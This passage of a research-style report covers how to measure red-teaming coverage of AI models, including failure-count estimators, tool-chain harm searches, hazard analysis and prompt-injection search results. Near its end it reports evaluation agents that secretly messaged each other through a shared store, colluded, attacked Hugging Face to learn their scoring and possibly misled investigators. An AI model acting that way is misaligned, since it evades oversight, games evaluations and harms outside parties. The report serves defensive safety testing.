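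A team that publishes coverage should therefore number the versions of its scheme and recalculate old figures after each revision. Otherwise, a reader might think the drop from 100 to 80 percent means that testing became less thorough. The team also needs new incidents for its next check, because it has now used the old ones to build the scheme.

### Discovery curves

A scheme's broad categories appear complete long before its detailed labels do. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 17 upper-level categories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 17 categories but, on average, only 81 percent of the labels. It took 500 runs to reach 95 percent and 2,000 to reach 99 percent. The rarest labels included sycophancy and misreading a tool's output.

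These percentages are shares of the labels found in the full set, so they don't show whether another 3,000 runs would have produced a twenty-seventh label. They do give a curve, though. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published error taxonomies usually report only the final number of categories. One had 17 categories for at least 10,000 failures, and another had 15 to 20 for about 300,000. The similar totals may reflect how many categories a person is willing to name more than how many kinds of error exist. The paper proposes drawing repeated samples of different sizes from one set of failures and plotting how many types each contains. If the curve is still rising at the largest sample size, more types probably remain to be found.

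### The missing mass

Statisticians can estimate how the curve would continue if the team collected more failures. Suppose a team has collected 200 failures and sorted them into 60 types, of which 18 appeared once and 9 appeared twice. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next failure, found in the same way, will be of a type the team has not seen. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of failures, which gives 18 ÷ 200, or 9 percent.

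This is because 18 of the 200 failures, or 9 percent, are of a type that none of the other 199 share. Each of those 18 would have been new if it had been found last, so the next failure should be of a new type about 9 percent of the time.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of failures, the probability that none of *n* independent failures is of that type is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected missing mass is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1). Dividing this by *n* gives the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 failures, which is almost the same as after *n*.

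The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the idea to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. The estimate can be imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error in the worst case is about 0.6 ÷ *n*. With *n* = 200 failures, the typical error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a true value of 4 or 14 percent would not be surprising.

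The team can also estimate the chance that its next *test* will reveal a new type of failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) adapts the method to cases where only some items are interesting, by dividing the number of interesting types seen once by the total number of draws. If the 200 failures came from 2,000 tests, the 18 types seen once give an estimate of 18 ÷ 2,000, or 0.9 percent. The paper calculates this separately for each source of items, so a red team could give more of its budget to the testers or programs still finding new types.

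### How many types are missing?

The missing mass could consist of a few fairly common types or hundreds of very rare ones. The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the number of missing types.

Suppose that each rare type appears λ times on average in 200 failures. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The team saw half as many types twice as it saw once, so λ/2 = 9 ÷ 18 and λ = 1. The number of unseen types is then the number seen once divided by λ, which is 18. In general:

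unseen types = (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18

Adding these to the 60 known types gives 78. This is a minimum because the formula treats all the rare types as equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the team will have missed more types than the formula estimates. Random variation can still push an individual estimate above the true number.

The same reasoning can help a team budget further tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to predict how many new types those tests would reveal. If each of the 18 unseen types appears on average once per 200 failures, each has a 63 percent chance of appearing in the next 200, so the team can expect to find about 11. Predictions further ahead are much less reliable. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates knowledge in language models that their outputs have not yet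 revealed, warns that the Good-Turing estimator has extremely high variance.

### What counts as a new type?

If a team defines types by the cells of its scheme, these estimates cover only failures in other cells of the scheme. To find out what the scheme leaves out, the team has to sort the failures into types without using the scheme, then count how many of the 60 types fit no cell. If six fit no cell, the scheme misses 10 percent of the known types. It may miss a larger share of the 18 unseen types, since the people who wrote it probably knew less about rare failures.

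*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical rule that needs no fixed list. A failure counts as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Two phishing emails with different wording would then usually count as one type, while a phone call that gets around the email filter would count as another.

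### Testers who repeat themselves

Good-Turing and Chao1 both assume that failures are independent draws from an unchanging source. Red teams often violate this assumption. If a team rewords every successful request twice and both rewordings work, every type appears at least three times. No type then appears just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the team has tried no new ideas.

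Programs that learn from their successes cause a similar problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which the attacks' spread in meaning fell 37 to 39 percent by the twelfth round, while their success rate rose above its starting level. The drop was smaller after the researchers adjusted for prompt length. When such a program stops finding new types, it may be because its attacks have become more alike.

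Böhme brought the species estimators to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a testing campaign as a search for species, such as bugs. Estimates based on how many species were seen only once or twice performed well for automated testing. But *STADS* also notes that when a program chooses new inputs based on how well earlier ones did, later discoveries depend on earlier ones. A red team can reduce this dependence by basing the estimate only on tests it chose at random and counting each idea once.

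The missing mass can be low even when a scheme has left out a catastrophic harm, because it weights types by how often they occur. A harm that makes up one in a million failures adds almost nothing to it, however serious. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

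### Deciding when to stop

A team that recalculates the missing mass every day and stops when it first drops below 5 percent will tend to stop on a day when the estimate is too low by chance. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the missing mass that stays valid no matter when the team stops.

The method works like a bet against the claim that the next test still has at least, say, a 5 percent chance of revealing a new type of failure. In a simplified version, the bettor starts with one unit. Each test that reveals nothing new multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each test that reveals a new type multiplies it by 0.05. If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a stake that large is good evidence against the claim. If no test reveals a new type, the bettor reaches 20 units after 62 tests. Because the chance of a new type falls as testing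 continues, the full method also includes bets of different sizes and bets that begin later, so that early discoveries don't permanently count against the team.

On SWE-Chat, a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than one valid for only a single check. Li and colleagues also mention earlier work from 2026 by Pal and colleagues that applied Good-Turing directly to AI evaluation, with a sample size fixed in advance.

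The basic method draws its tests from the tasks users are expected to bring. An extension allows tests from other sources if the team knows how those sources differ from real use. Red teams seldom know this because they deliberately write unusual requests. Their missing mass is therefore an estimate of what more of the same red teaming would find, and users or criminals may behave quite differently.

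### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one red team finds 40 types of failure and another finds 35, with 28 in common. The first team found 28 of the second team's 35 types, or 80 percent. If the teams worked independently, the first team should also have found about 80 percent of all types, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of types they have in common. Together the teams found 47 types, so about three remain unfound.

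If the teams think alike, this estimate is too low. Suppose the domain contains 100 types, of which 50 are easy to think of and 50 would not occur to either team. If the teams independently find 40 and 35 of the easy ones, they will share 40 × 35 ÷ 50 = 28 on average. These are the numbers in the example, so the formula gives 50 and misses half the domain. The teams can't detect this from the overlap, because the data would look the same if the other 50 types didn't exist.

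Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one team tests calls and the other tests emails, their findings may barely overlap even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the teams describe four of their 28 shared types so differently that nobody recognises the match, the overlap drops to 24 and the estimate rises to 58.

Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 software review sessions, and engineers have used it ever since to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that nobody knew the true number of defects in those sessions. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable results require at least four inspectors, so two red teams are probably too few for a reliable figure.

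*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a use closer to red teaming, which estimated how complete a security audit of a language model was by treating each of several auditing methods as a separate catch. It also cites a less encouraging attempt to count labelling errors with several AI judges, in which the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

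Teams with different backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors, ChatGPT and Gemini looked for usability defects. The humans found 72. The two AI systems together found 88, of which 33 were among the humans' 72 (46 percent) and 55 were new. The two-team formula then suggests a total of 72 × 88 ÷ 33 = 192 defects, well above the 127 found. The study reports a recall of 57 percent for the humans, but that is their share of the known defects, and it would be about 38 percent if there were really 192. The estimate of 192 may be too high, because people and AI systems might be good at noticing different kinds of defect, like the teams that split calls and emails between them.

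### A measure taken from inside the model

All these estimates require somebody to sort failures into types. *RACC* instead measures how widely a set of prompts activates a model's internal representations of harm. It does so in four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful "calibration" prompts through the model and record its internal activity as long lists of numbers, taken from its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these lists differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
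3. Run each test prompt and measure how far its activity lies along each direction.
4. Calculate coverage from these measurements with six criteria.

The directions often correspond to recognisable subjects. In the model Vicuna, for example, the prompts furthest along one direction were about weapons. Those furthest along another were about deception and came from two different categories of the original dataset.

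The researchers started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added rewordings of them, harmless prompts, or successful jailbreaks. A good measure of safety testing should rise little when rewordings or harmless prompts are added, and more when successful jailbreaks are added. The table gives the average percentage change in each score for three models, using prompts from the ORBench dataset.

| Criterion | What it measures | Rewordings | Harmless prompts | Jailbreaks |
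|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Feature Coverage | Share of directions that some prompt activates strongly | +3.7% | +0.3% | +8.6% |
| Top-K Feature Coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt | +15.4% | +8.8% | +24.8% |
| Feature Intensity Coverage | Share of strength levels reached, with ten per direction | +3.6% | +0.8% | +14.8% |
| Semantic Cluster Coverage | Share of 32 clusters that contain a prompt | +4.9% | +1.2% | +26.8% |
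| Pairwise Concept Coverage | Share of pairs of directions that some prompt activates together | +5.3% | +1.3% | +11.1% |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage | Share of clusters with a prompt far from the centre | +7.5% | +3.8% | +21.3% |
| Average of the six | | +6.7% | +2.7% | +17.9% |
| Average of five older measures | Activity of individual neurons | +21.7% | +43.3% | +12.9% |

The older measures rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, so they are nearly useless for this purpose. The *RACC* scores also responded to variety. With the number of prompts held at 100, the average score was 52 percent higher when the prompts came from ten harm categories rather than two.

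A red team could use this to check its figures. If its scheme coverage keeps rising but its *RACC* score doesn't, the new cells may differ in name only. If its tests fill every cell but never reach one of the clusters, the team can read the calibration prompts in that cluster to look for a value or facet missing from the scheme.

But the calibration prompts also have omissions. The researchers drew them evenly from the categories of existing datasets, so the measure relies on those datasets' schemes instead of the red team's. In one experiment, they calibrated the measure on two categories and tested prompts from two others. The average score was 25 percent lower than for prompts from the calibration categories. Exploring a harm missing from the calibration set could therefore lower a team's score. Calibration prompts based on held-out incident reports would make the comparison more useful,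 although they would omit any harm the reports omit.

The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers have but most outside testers don't. The researchers tested it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Do facets welcome new harms?

Ranganathan argued that a fixed list of classes might suit a closed body of knowledge, but that real knowledge keeps growing in directions nobody can foresee. Combining facets was supposed to make room for new subjects. Hjørland objects that a new subject may need new concepts instead of a new combination of old ones.

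The fraud examples support both of them. The call to reassure an 80-year-old who had already paid the fake grandson needed only existing values. The parking-meter codes needed a new value, and the deceived shopping agent needed a new facet. Ranganathan was right that such additions take little work, since five or ten requests can restore pair coverage. But someone has to notice that one is needed, and a faceted scheme makes that no easier than a list does. It may even make it harder, because thousands of untested cells can keep a team busy for months without anyone looking outside the scheme.

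*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* finds the same pattern in cryptography and medicine. Its examples include side channels, such as power use or timing, through which a device leaks a secret, and pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that measure blood oxygen. In each case the evaluation was sound within its limits, and the failure stayed hidden until somebody looked from outside the procedure.

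### Open-ended red teaming

Open-ended red teaming can find risks that a scheme has left out, because testers search for risks that nobody has listed instead of working through known categories. For the fraud scheme, a team could reserve part of its budget for testers who have never seen the facets, and classify their findings only afterwards. If any findings fit no cell, the team would then review the scheme.

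In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar rule for company policy. When open-ended red teaming reveals a new risk, or a new route to a known one, the company should do further risk modelling, which means working out step by step how the risk could lead to harm. They add that one finding may require changes to several risk models. They also want companies to explain why their open-ended testers have enough time, access and expertise.

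One study scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria. No company scored above 10 percent for committing to look for unknown risks before release. NVIDIA scored 10 percent for committing to feed red-team findings back into risk models, and the other eleven scored zero. Commitments to monitor for new risks after release were slightly more common. Meta scored 63 percent on these, but no other company scored above 25 percent. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

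## Which harm pathways stay hidden when every cell has been tested?

A cell in a facet scheme describes one request, and testing it means reading the reply. But a harm pathway, a sequence of steps that ends in harm, may run through several requests, people or AI agents. A team could test all 3,840 cells of the fraud scheme without finding a failure, and still miss that the model helps with a fraud when the requests arrive in a certain order. It could also miss harms that arise only when tools or agents that work properly on their own are combined.

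### Requests in a particular order

A chat model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, and most of the models tested with HARM became less safe as conversations went on. A model might therefore refuse to write a plea for money if a user asks outright, but write one after helping with a dating profile and some friendly messages.

A team can test every cell, but there are far too many sequences of cells to test them all. The fraud scheme's 3,840 cells form about 57 billion ordered sequences of three different cells (3,840 × 3,839 × 3,838). At one sequence per second, testing them all would take about 1,800 years.

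Software testers address this problem with a *sequence covering array*, a set of tests in which any *t* events occur in every possible order. It applies the idea of t-way coverage to order instead of combinations. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes a factory system with six steps, such as connecting a pressure gauge and engaging a motor, which operators might carry out in any of 720 orders. Ten tests are enough to cover all six possible orders of any three steps.

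So few tests are enough because the three steps don't have to be next to each other. Each test contains all six steps, so it covers 20 of the 120 ordered triples. Two tests can cover every ordered pair, however many steps there are, because the second can reverse the first.

Reviews of software failures support this design, because the failures usually depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not immediately before it. In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) used an array of twelve tests on a system that connects several devices to a laptop and found several errors that the order of two steps could not explain.

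The fraud scheme has few enough stages for this method. Its five stages can be arranged in 120 orders, but NIST's array for five events covers every ordered triple in eight tests of five requests each, or 40 requests in total. A team could keep the other facets fixed, for example by testing only a romance scam conducted by private message, and check whether the model writes the handover message more readily after it has helped with preparation and persuasion.

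Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied sequence covering arrays to a language model in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions from eight subjects and changed the order of the four answer options. They tested the original order and six others, which together put any three options in every possible relative order. The model changed its answer at least once on 21 percent of the marketing questions and 98 percent of the algebra questions. For four subjects they also ran all 24 orders, and the six tests had detected between 78 and 100 percent of the questions with unstable answers.

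This is encouraging, but some of the changes may have nothing to do with order. The model sometimes changed its answer even when the question and the order stayed the same. It also got only 21 percent of the algebra questions right, which is worse than guessing, so many of those answers may have been close to random. The study didn't compare the six chosen orders with six random ones, which might have done nearly as well. Four options inside one prompt are also a much simpler sequence than a conversation.

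Sequence covering arrays become impractical when there are many events, because every test must include every event once. The number of tests grows slowly. NIST lists arrays of eight tests for five events and 44 tests for 100 events, and a proof by Kuhn and colleagues implies that 136 tests would be enough for all 3,840 cells. But each of those tests would be a conversation of 3,840 requests, and the whole set would contain over 520,000 requests.

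Such a conversation would also be a poor imitation of a fraud. For any three requests, an average of nearly a thousand others would come between each one and the next. This may not matter in ordinary software, where a connected device stays connected. But everything in between could affect a language model's reply, so the test would reveal little about how the model responds to a fraudster who sends the same three requests in a row.

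Two other restrictions make the arrays awkward for conversations. An event can't occur twice in a test, although a persistent user may ask for the same thing five times. Some orders also make no sense, since a user can't ask a model to make "the last message" more urgent before the model has written one. Kuhn and colleagues had to rearrange six of their twelve tests of the laptop system because those tests tried to run a scan before opening the program that performs it. The arrays are therefore most useful for a single facet, or for a short list of cells that incident reports show following one another.

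### When every answer is harmless

People can sometimes assemble something harmful from individually harmless answers, which may come from different models. This is an example of a general principle in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) that components can be safe individually but vulnerable together.

Testing each cell more often doesn't reveal harm that exists only in the combined result, because a judge who reads each answer separately will correctly find no harm in it. The team therefore has to test outcomes by giving a tester a goal and a limited number of requests, letting the tester use several conversations or models, and judging what the tester has at the end. It should also find out what a tester could assemble without any AI model. Otherwise it may blame the model for facts that anyone could have looked up.

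For the fraud scheme, this means dropping the facets for stage and help requested, since they describe a request rather than a fraud. The other four facets give 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 kinds of fraud to attempt from start to finish. Squire's furniture scam was already a test of this type, because its main result was whether the buyer paid.

The smaller number understates the work, because each attempt takes much more effort. Twenty attempts at each kind of fraud would come to 3,840, the same as the number of cells, but each attempt might take a tester a day. Some labels also change during an attempt. A romance scam may begin with a public dating profile and end with a telephone call, so the team needs a rule for which channel to record, such as the one in use at handover.

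A failed attempt is also weak evidence of safety. If a tester gives up after 50 requests, a different 50 might have worked. A developer can include other companies' models in its tests, but it can't watch for the same pattern in real use because it sees only the requests users send to its own model.

### Tools that cause harm together

With AI agents, harmless steps can add up to harm even when nobody intends it. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent looks up the payments, refunds, order and support ticket, then posts a summary to the billing channel. But an outside debt collection company shares that channel, so it receives the customer's contact details and purchase records.

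In October 2026, Jung and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, published their method for finding such cases. They simulated 30 online services with a total of 914 tools for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. A language model listed what each tool does, what it needs before it can run, and what harm it might cause. The researchers then drew a link from one tool to another wherever the first could supply something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates a document links to one that shares documents.

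The resulting graph has 29,367 links, about 3.5 percent of all the possible ones. The program searches it backwards from a harmful outcome:

1. Choose a harm from a list of ten, such as a leak of sensitive information.
2. Choose a tool that could cause it directly, such as one that posts messages.
3. Follow a random link back to a tool that could have come before, and repeat this up to a set length.
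4. Reverse the path, then write a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the path could lead to the harm.
5. Give the request to the agent and see what it does.

The program also uses the results to build new paths. When a path causes harm, the program swaps some of the path's less important tools for their neighbours in the graph. When an agent gets stuck, the program identifies what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps. Paths with swapped tools caused harm 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for random paths. Repaired paths, all of which had failed before, caused harm 15.5 percent of the time.

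Jung and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods in which a language model proposes the steps. STAC joins harmless tool calls into harmful chains, and TRACE divides a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents. A scenario counted as harmful only if two AI judges agreed that harm had occurred, that it had a plausible cause and that the user had not asked for anything harmful.

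| Agent | Harmful: X-AgentRed | Harmful: STAC | Harmful: TRACE | Tools used: X-AgentRed | Tools used: STAC | Tools used: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 14.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 37.1% | 15.1% | 19.4% |
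| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |

X-AgentRed's 1,000 scenarios produced 192 harmful outcomes, but the judges found evidence of harm in the agent's response to the opening request in only 11 of them. A team that tested only single requests would probably have missed most of the rest. The gap may partly reflect the method, since the program kept adapting its follow-up requests until harm occurred or it ran out of turns.

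The advantage over the other methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Jung and colleagues ran each comparison once, in a simulation where a language model invented the tools' replies. They ran STAC's scenarios from beginning to end, although STAC normally supplies the earlier steps and tests only the last. The judges also often disagreed. Counting every scenario in which either judge found harm would have raised X-AgentRed's rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

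The coverage figures count tools rather than paths, so they measure single-value coverage. X-AgentRed's agents made about 23 tool calls per scenario, or about 5,800 across 250 scenarios. Even if every pair of consecutive calls had followed a different link, the calls would have covered only about 19 percent of the graph's links.

A set of tests can also cover individual tools more evenly while covering fewer combinations of them. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) compared 100 tool sequences that a language model proposed for an airline's agent with 100 that a simple statistical model generated. The language model's sequences used the individual tools more evenly, but only 56 of them were distinct, compared with 68 of the statistical model's. This gives some support to Jung and colleagues' argument that language models tend to propose familiar combinations.

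The graph limits what this method can find because it contains only known tools and only links that a language model rated as plausible. The search also starts from ten kinds of harm, so it can't trace a path back from a harm that isn't on the list. When a service adds a tool, the team has to update the graph.

### Harms that belong to no single part

Some harms come from how agents affect one another. Suppose one shop's pricing agent always charges 10 percent more than a rival because the shop has better reviews, and the rival's agent always charges 2 percent less than the shop. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they multiply prices by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 each round, so after 50 rounds prices are about 43 times higher. Testing either agent against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

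Other harms accumulate across requests that each look ordinary. One request for a favourable product review does little damage, but ten thousand can make a marketplace's ratings worthless. The best remedy is to count similar requests after release. However, this works only after the harm has begun, and a user can evade the count by spreading requests over several accounts or companies.

Experiments have found group effects among language models too. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes populations of agents that settled on shared conventions and developed a collective bias that the agents did not show individually. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that competed for resources, passed work along a chain or made decisions as a group. It concludes that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent the resulting failures. *EAIR* (2026), which examines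 what goes wrong when agents in a company hand work to one another, gives a related list of fifteen risks, including conformity and behaviour resembling collusion.

A team could add facets for the group, such as its size and the pattern of connections between its agents. The pattern is a natural choice because *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that densely connected agents coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparse connections slow both the spread and the correction of errors. With three patterns (a chain, a hub and everyone connected to everyone) and four group sizes, the team would have twelve systems to build. *Agentic Microphysics* lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three broad failures. These would work better as labels for results than as facets for planning tests, because nobody knows which one will occur until the test is over.

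Multi-agent systems need to be built and tested as a whole. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of single agents can't predict collusion, leaks between agents or errors that spread from one to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be used, in a controlled environment, and letting them interact for many rounds, because such failures often take time to develop. This is the best available remedy, but it is expensive. Sinha and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations.

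### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents at once, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated what happened with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

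The investigators concluded that the group had done things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Testing one agent could not have revealed this behavior, because there would have been no other agents to help. Testing every pair would not have been practical either, since the 1,200 agents formed 719,400 possible pairs.

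*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood Research's version of the same report, lists several conditions that contributed to the incident. Each suggests a facet that might have helped testers anticipate it. The table compares what OpenAI intended with what happened.

| Possible facet | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Tens of thousands at once | The same |
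| Time allowed | Several days for some agents | The same |
| Contact between agents | None | Agents left messages in a shared software store |
| Whether the task is possible | Yes | An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the required way |

The last two facets seem the most useful, because impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat and the shared store let them cooperate. But a team that filled in its scheme from the evaluation's design would have gotten both values wrong, recording thousands of isolated agents with solvable tasks and considering that cell tested.

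A better facet would record what agents can reach, not what contact they are meant to have. Its values could be "nothing in common", "something that both can read" and "something that both can change". Someone would have to inspect the system to choose between them. That inspection would have had a good chance of finding the shared store, although it wouldn't have predicted an attack on another company.

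The general danger was in the literature a year before the incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists an AI agent creating unauthorised communication channels as a hazard. Its example is a hidden connection to an outside service, but the value already had literary warrant. There had also been earlier cases. Redwood Research cites a statement by OpenAI that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so OpenAI's own records could have supplied the value if somebody had recognised the pattern in time.

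Even so, it is easy to choose the right facets in hindsight. The incident surprised one of the investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. Nobody has published a repeat of the evaluation with one condition changed, so it is unclear whether the agents would have cooperated if all their tasks had been possible, or if there had been only a hundred agents.

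The incident also shows two limits of testing whole systems. It happened during an evaluation, so a realistic test with thousands of agents can itself cause harm if the environment isn't secure. The records of a large test are also hard to analyse. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

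### Searching for deviations and causes

Engineers in other industries look for hidden pathways with hazard analysis. They start from what a system should do and ask how it could deviate, or from an accident and ask what could cause it, rather than combining values.

The best-known method for finding deviations is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which came from ICI, the chemical company where Vickery had worked. A team divides a plant into sections, states what each should do, and applies a standard list of guide words. For a pipe that should carry liquid to a tank, the team might take "no" to mean a blockage and "reverse" to mean liquid flowing back. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) reviews HAZOP among methods that could make systems built on language models safer.

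The same words apply to an evaluation of AI agents. Suppose each agent is meant to work alone on its own task and submit an answer for scoring.

| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent can't do the task |
| More | The agent runs for much longer than expected |
| Less | The agent stops before it has finished |
| As well as | The agent does its task and also contacts other agents |
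| Part of | The agent submits an answer but skips the required method |
| Reverse | The agent changes the scoring system, instead of the system scoring the agent |
| Other than | The agent works on something else |

Several of these rows resemble the July incident. Hindsight makes the table easier to fill in, but the guide words are decades old, and "as well as" would prompt a team to ask about extra activity in any system. A facet scheme has no equivalent prompt, so it includes contact between agents only if somebody has already thought of that value.

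A fault tree works in the other direction, from an accident to its causes. For isolated agents to exchange messages, one agent must be able to write somewhere, another must be able to read what it wrote, and the second must have a reason to look there. All three conditions are necessary, so the tree joins them with "and". The place might be a software store, a log or an outside website, and any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with "or". Engineers then check which conditions the real system meets.

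X-AgentRed's backward search is similar, but each of its paths is a single chain, whereas a fault tree can require several causes at once. A red team can use the tree to choose tests, running one for each set of causes that is just enough to produce the accident. If any one of the three places would be enough, there are three such sets. This list is much shorter than a list of every combination of conditions, but it omits any cause the engineers didn't think of.

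STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method that Mylius applies to AI. It concentrates on the people and programs that control a system, and looks for ways in which their actions could become unsafe even when no component has broken. Two engineers at Google tried it part-time for five months, and the company reported that doing the same analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The analyst considers four possibilities for every control action. Suppose an AI shopping agent has to ask its user to approve each payment:

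- The agent doesn't ask.
- The agent asks, but leaves out the name of the seller.
- The agent asks after it has sent the money.
- The approval remains valid for later payments.

All four failures could cost the user money, but the fraud scheme includes none of them because it has no facet for safeguards. The team could add one with the four kinds of failure as values, but that would increase the number of cells from 3,840 to 15,360. A separate scheme would need far fewer cells. If the agent has six safeguards, crossing them with the four kinds of failure gives 24 cells.

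*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) automates STPA in nearly the same way. Its software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of failure, and a language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. This is a facet scheme with full coverage by design. Its weakness, as usual with such schemes, is that the slots depend on the model's initial description of the system, so a controller missing from that description gets none.

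Hazard analysis also needs a clear idea of what the system is for. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises the usual methods for starting from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", when users can give a modern robot any instruction. A general chatbot presents the same problem because its users may want almost anything. Hazard analysis is much better suited to an agent with known tools, permissions and approval steps. For such an agent, a red team could use hazard analysis to find values and facets that the team's sources don't mention, then use the scheme to count which combinations it has tested.

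## Does a higher coverage figure mean a safer model?

A higher coverage figure doesn't by itself mean a safer model, because coverage measures how much was tested. If a team tests every cell, scheme coverage is 100 percent whether the model refuses every request or helps with all of them. Where researchers count only successful attacks, a higher figure means that more kinds of attack work against the model. The broadest search in *AutoPI* succeeded with 31 of 34 known attack techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, but with only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5. Stricter labelling of the few successes against Haiku may explain part of the gap.

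A developer might still want high coverage for other reasons. There is fairly good evidence that broader testing finds more kinds of failure, and thinner evidence that training a model on this wider range of failures makes it more robust. Coverage figures are a poor way to compare models, though outsiders might hope to use them for that.

### Does broader testing find more kinds of failure?

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. One part of the program looks for new weaknesses, and another confirms and extends those already found. Besides the success rate, the paper reports how many distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment worked.

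*AutoPI* reports the results of running each part of *ASPIRE* alone. It also makes a similar comparison between two searches of its own, which had 529 attempts at each scenario.

| Search | Success rate | Different kinds of success |
|---|---|---|
| *ASPIRE*, exploiting only | 45.5% of tests | 24 combinations |
| *ASPIRE*, exploring only | 40.0% of tests | 81 combinations |
| *AutoPI*, refining one strong attack | 67.0% of scenarios | 20 techniques |
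| *AutoPI*, trying every technique on a list | 42.9% of scenarios | 31 techniques |

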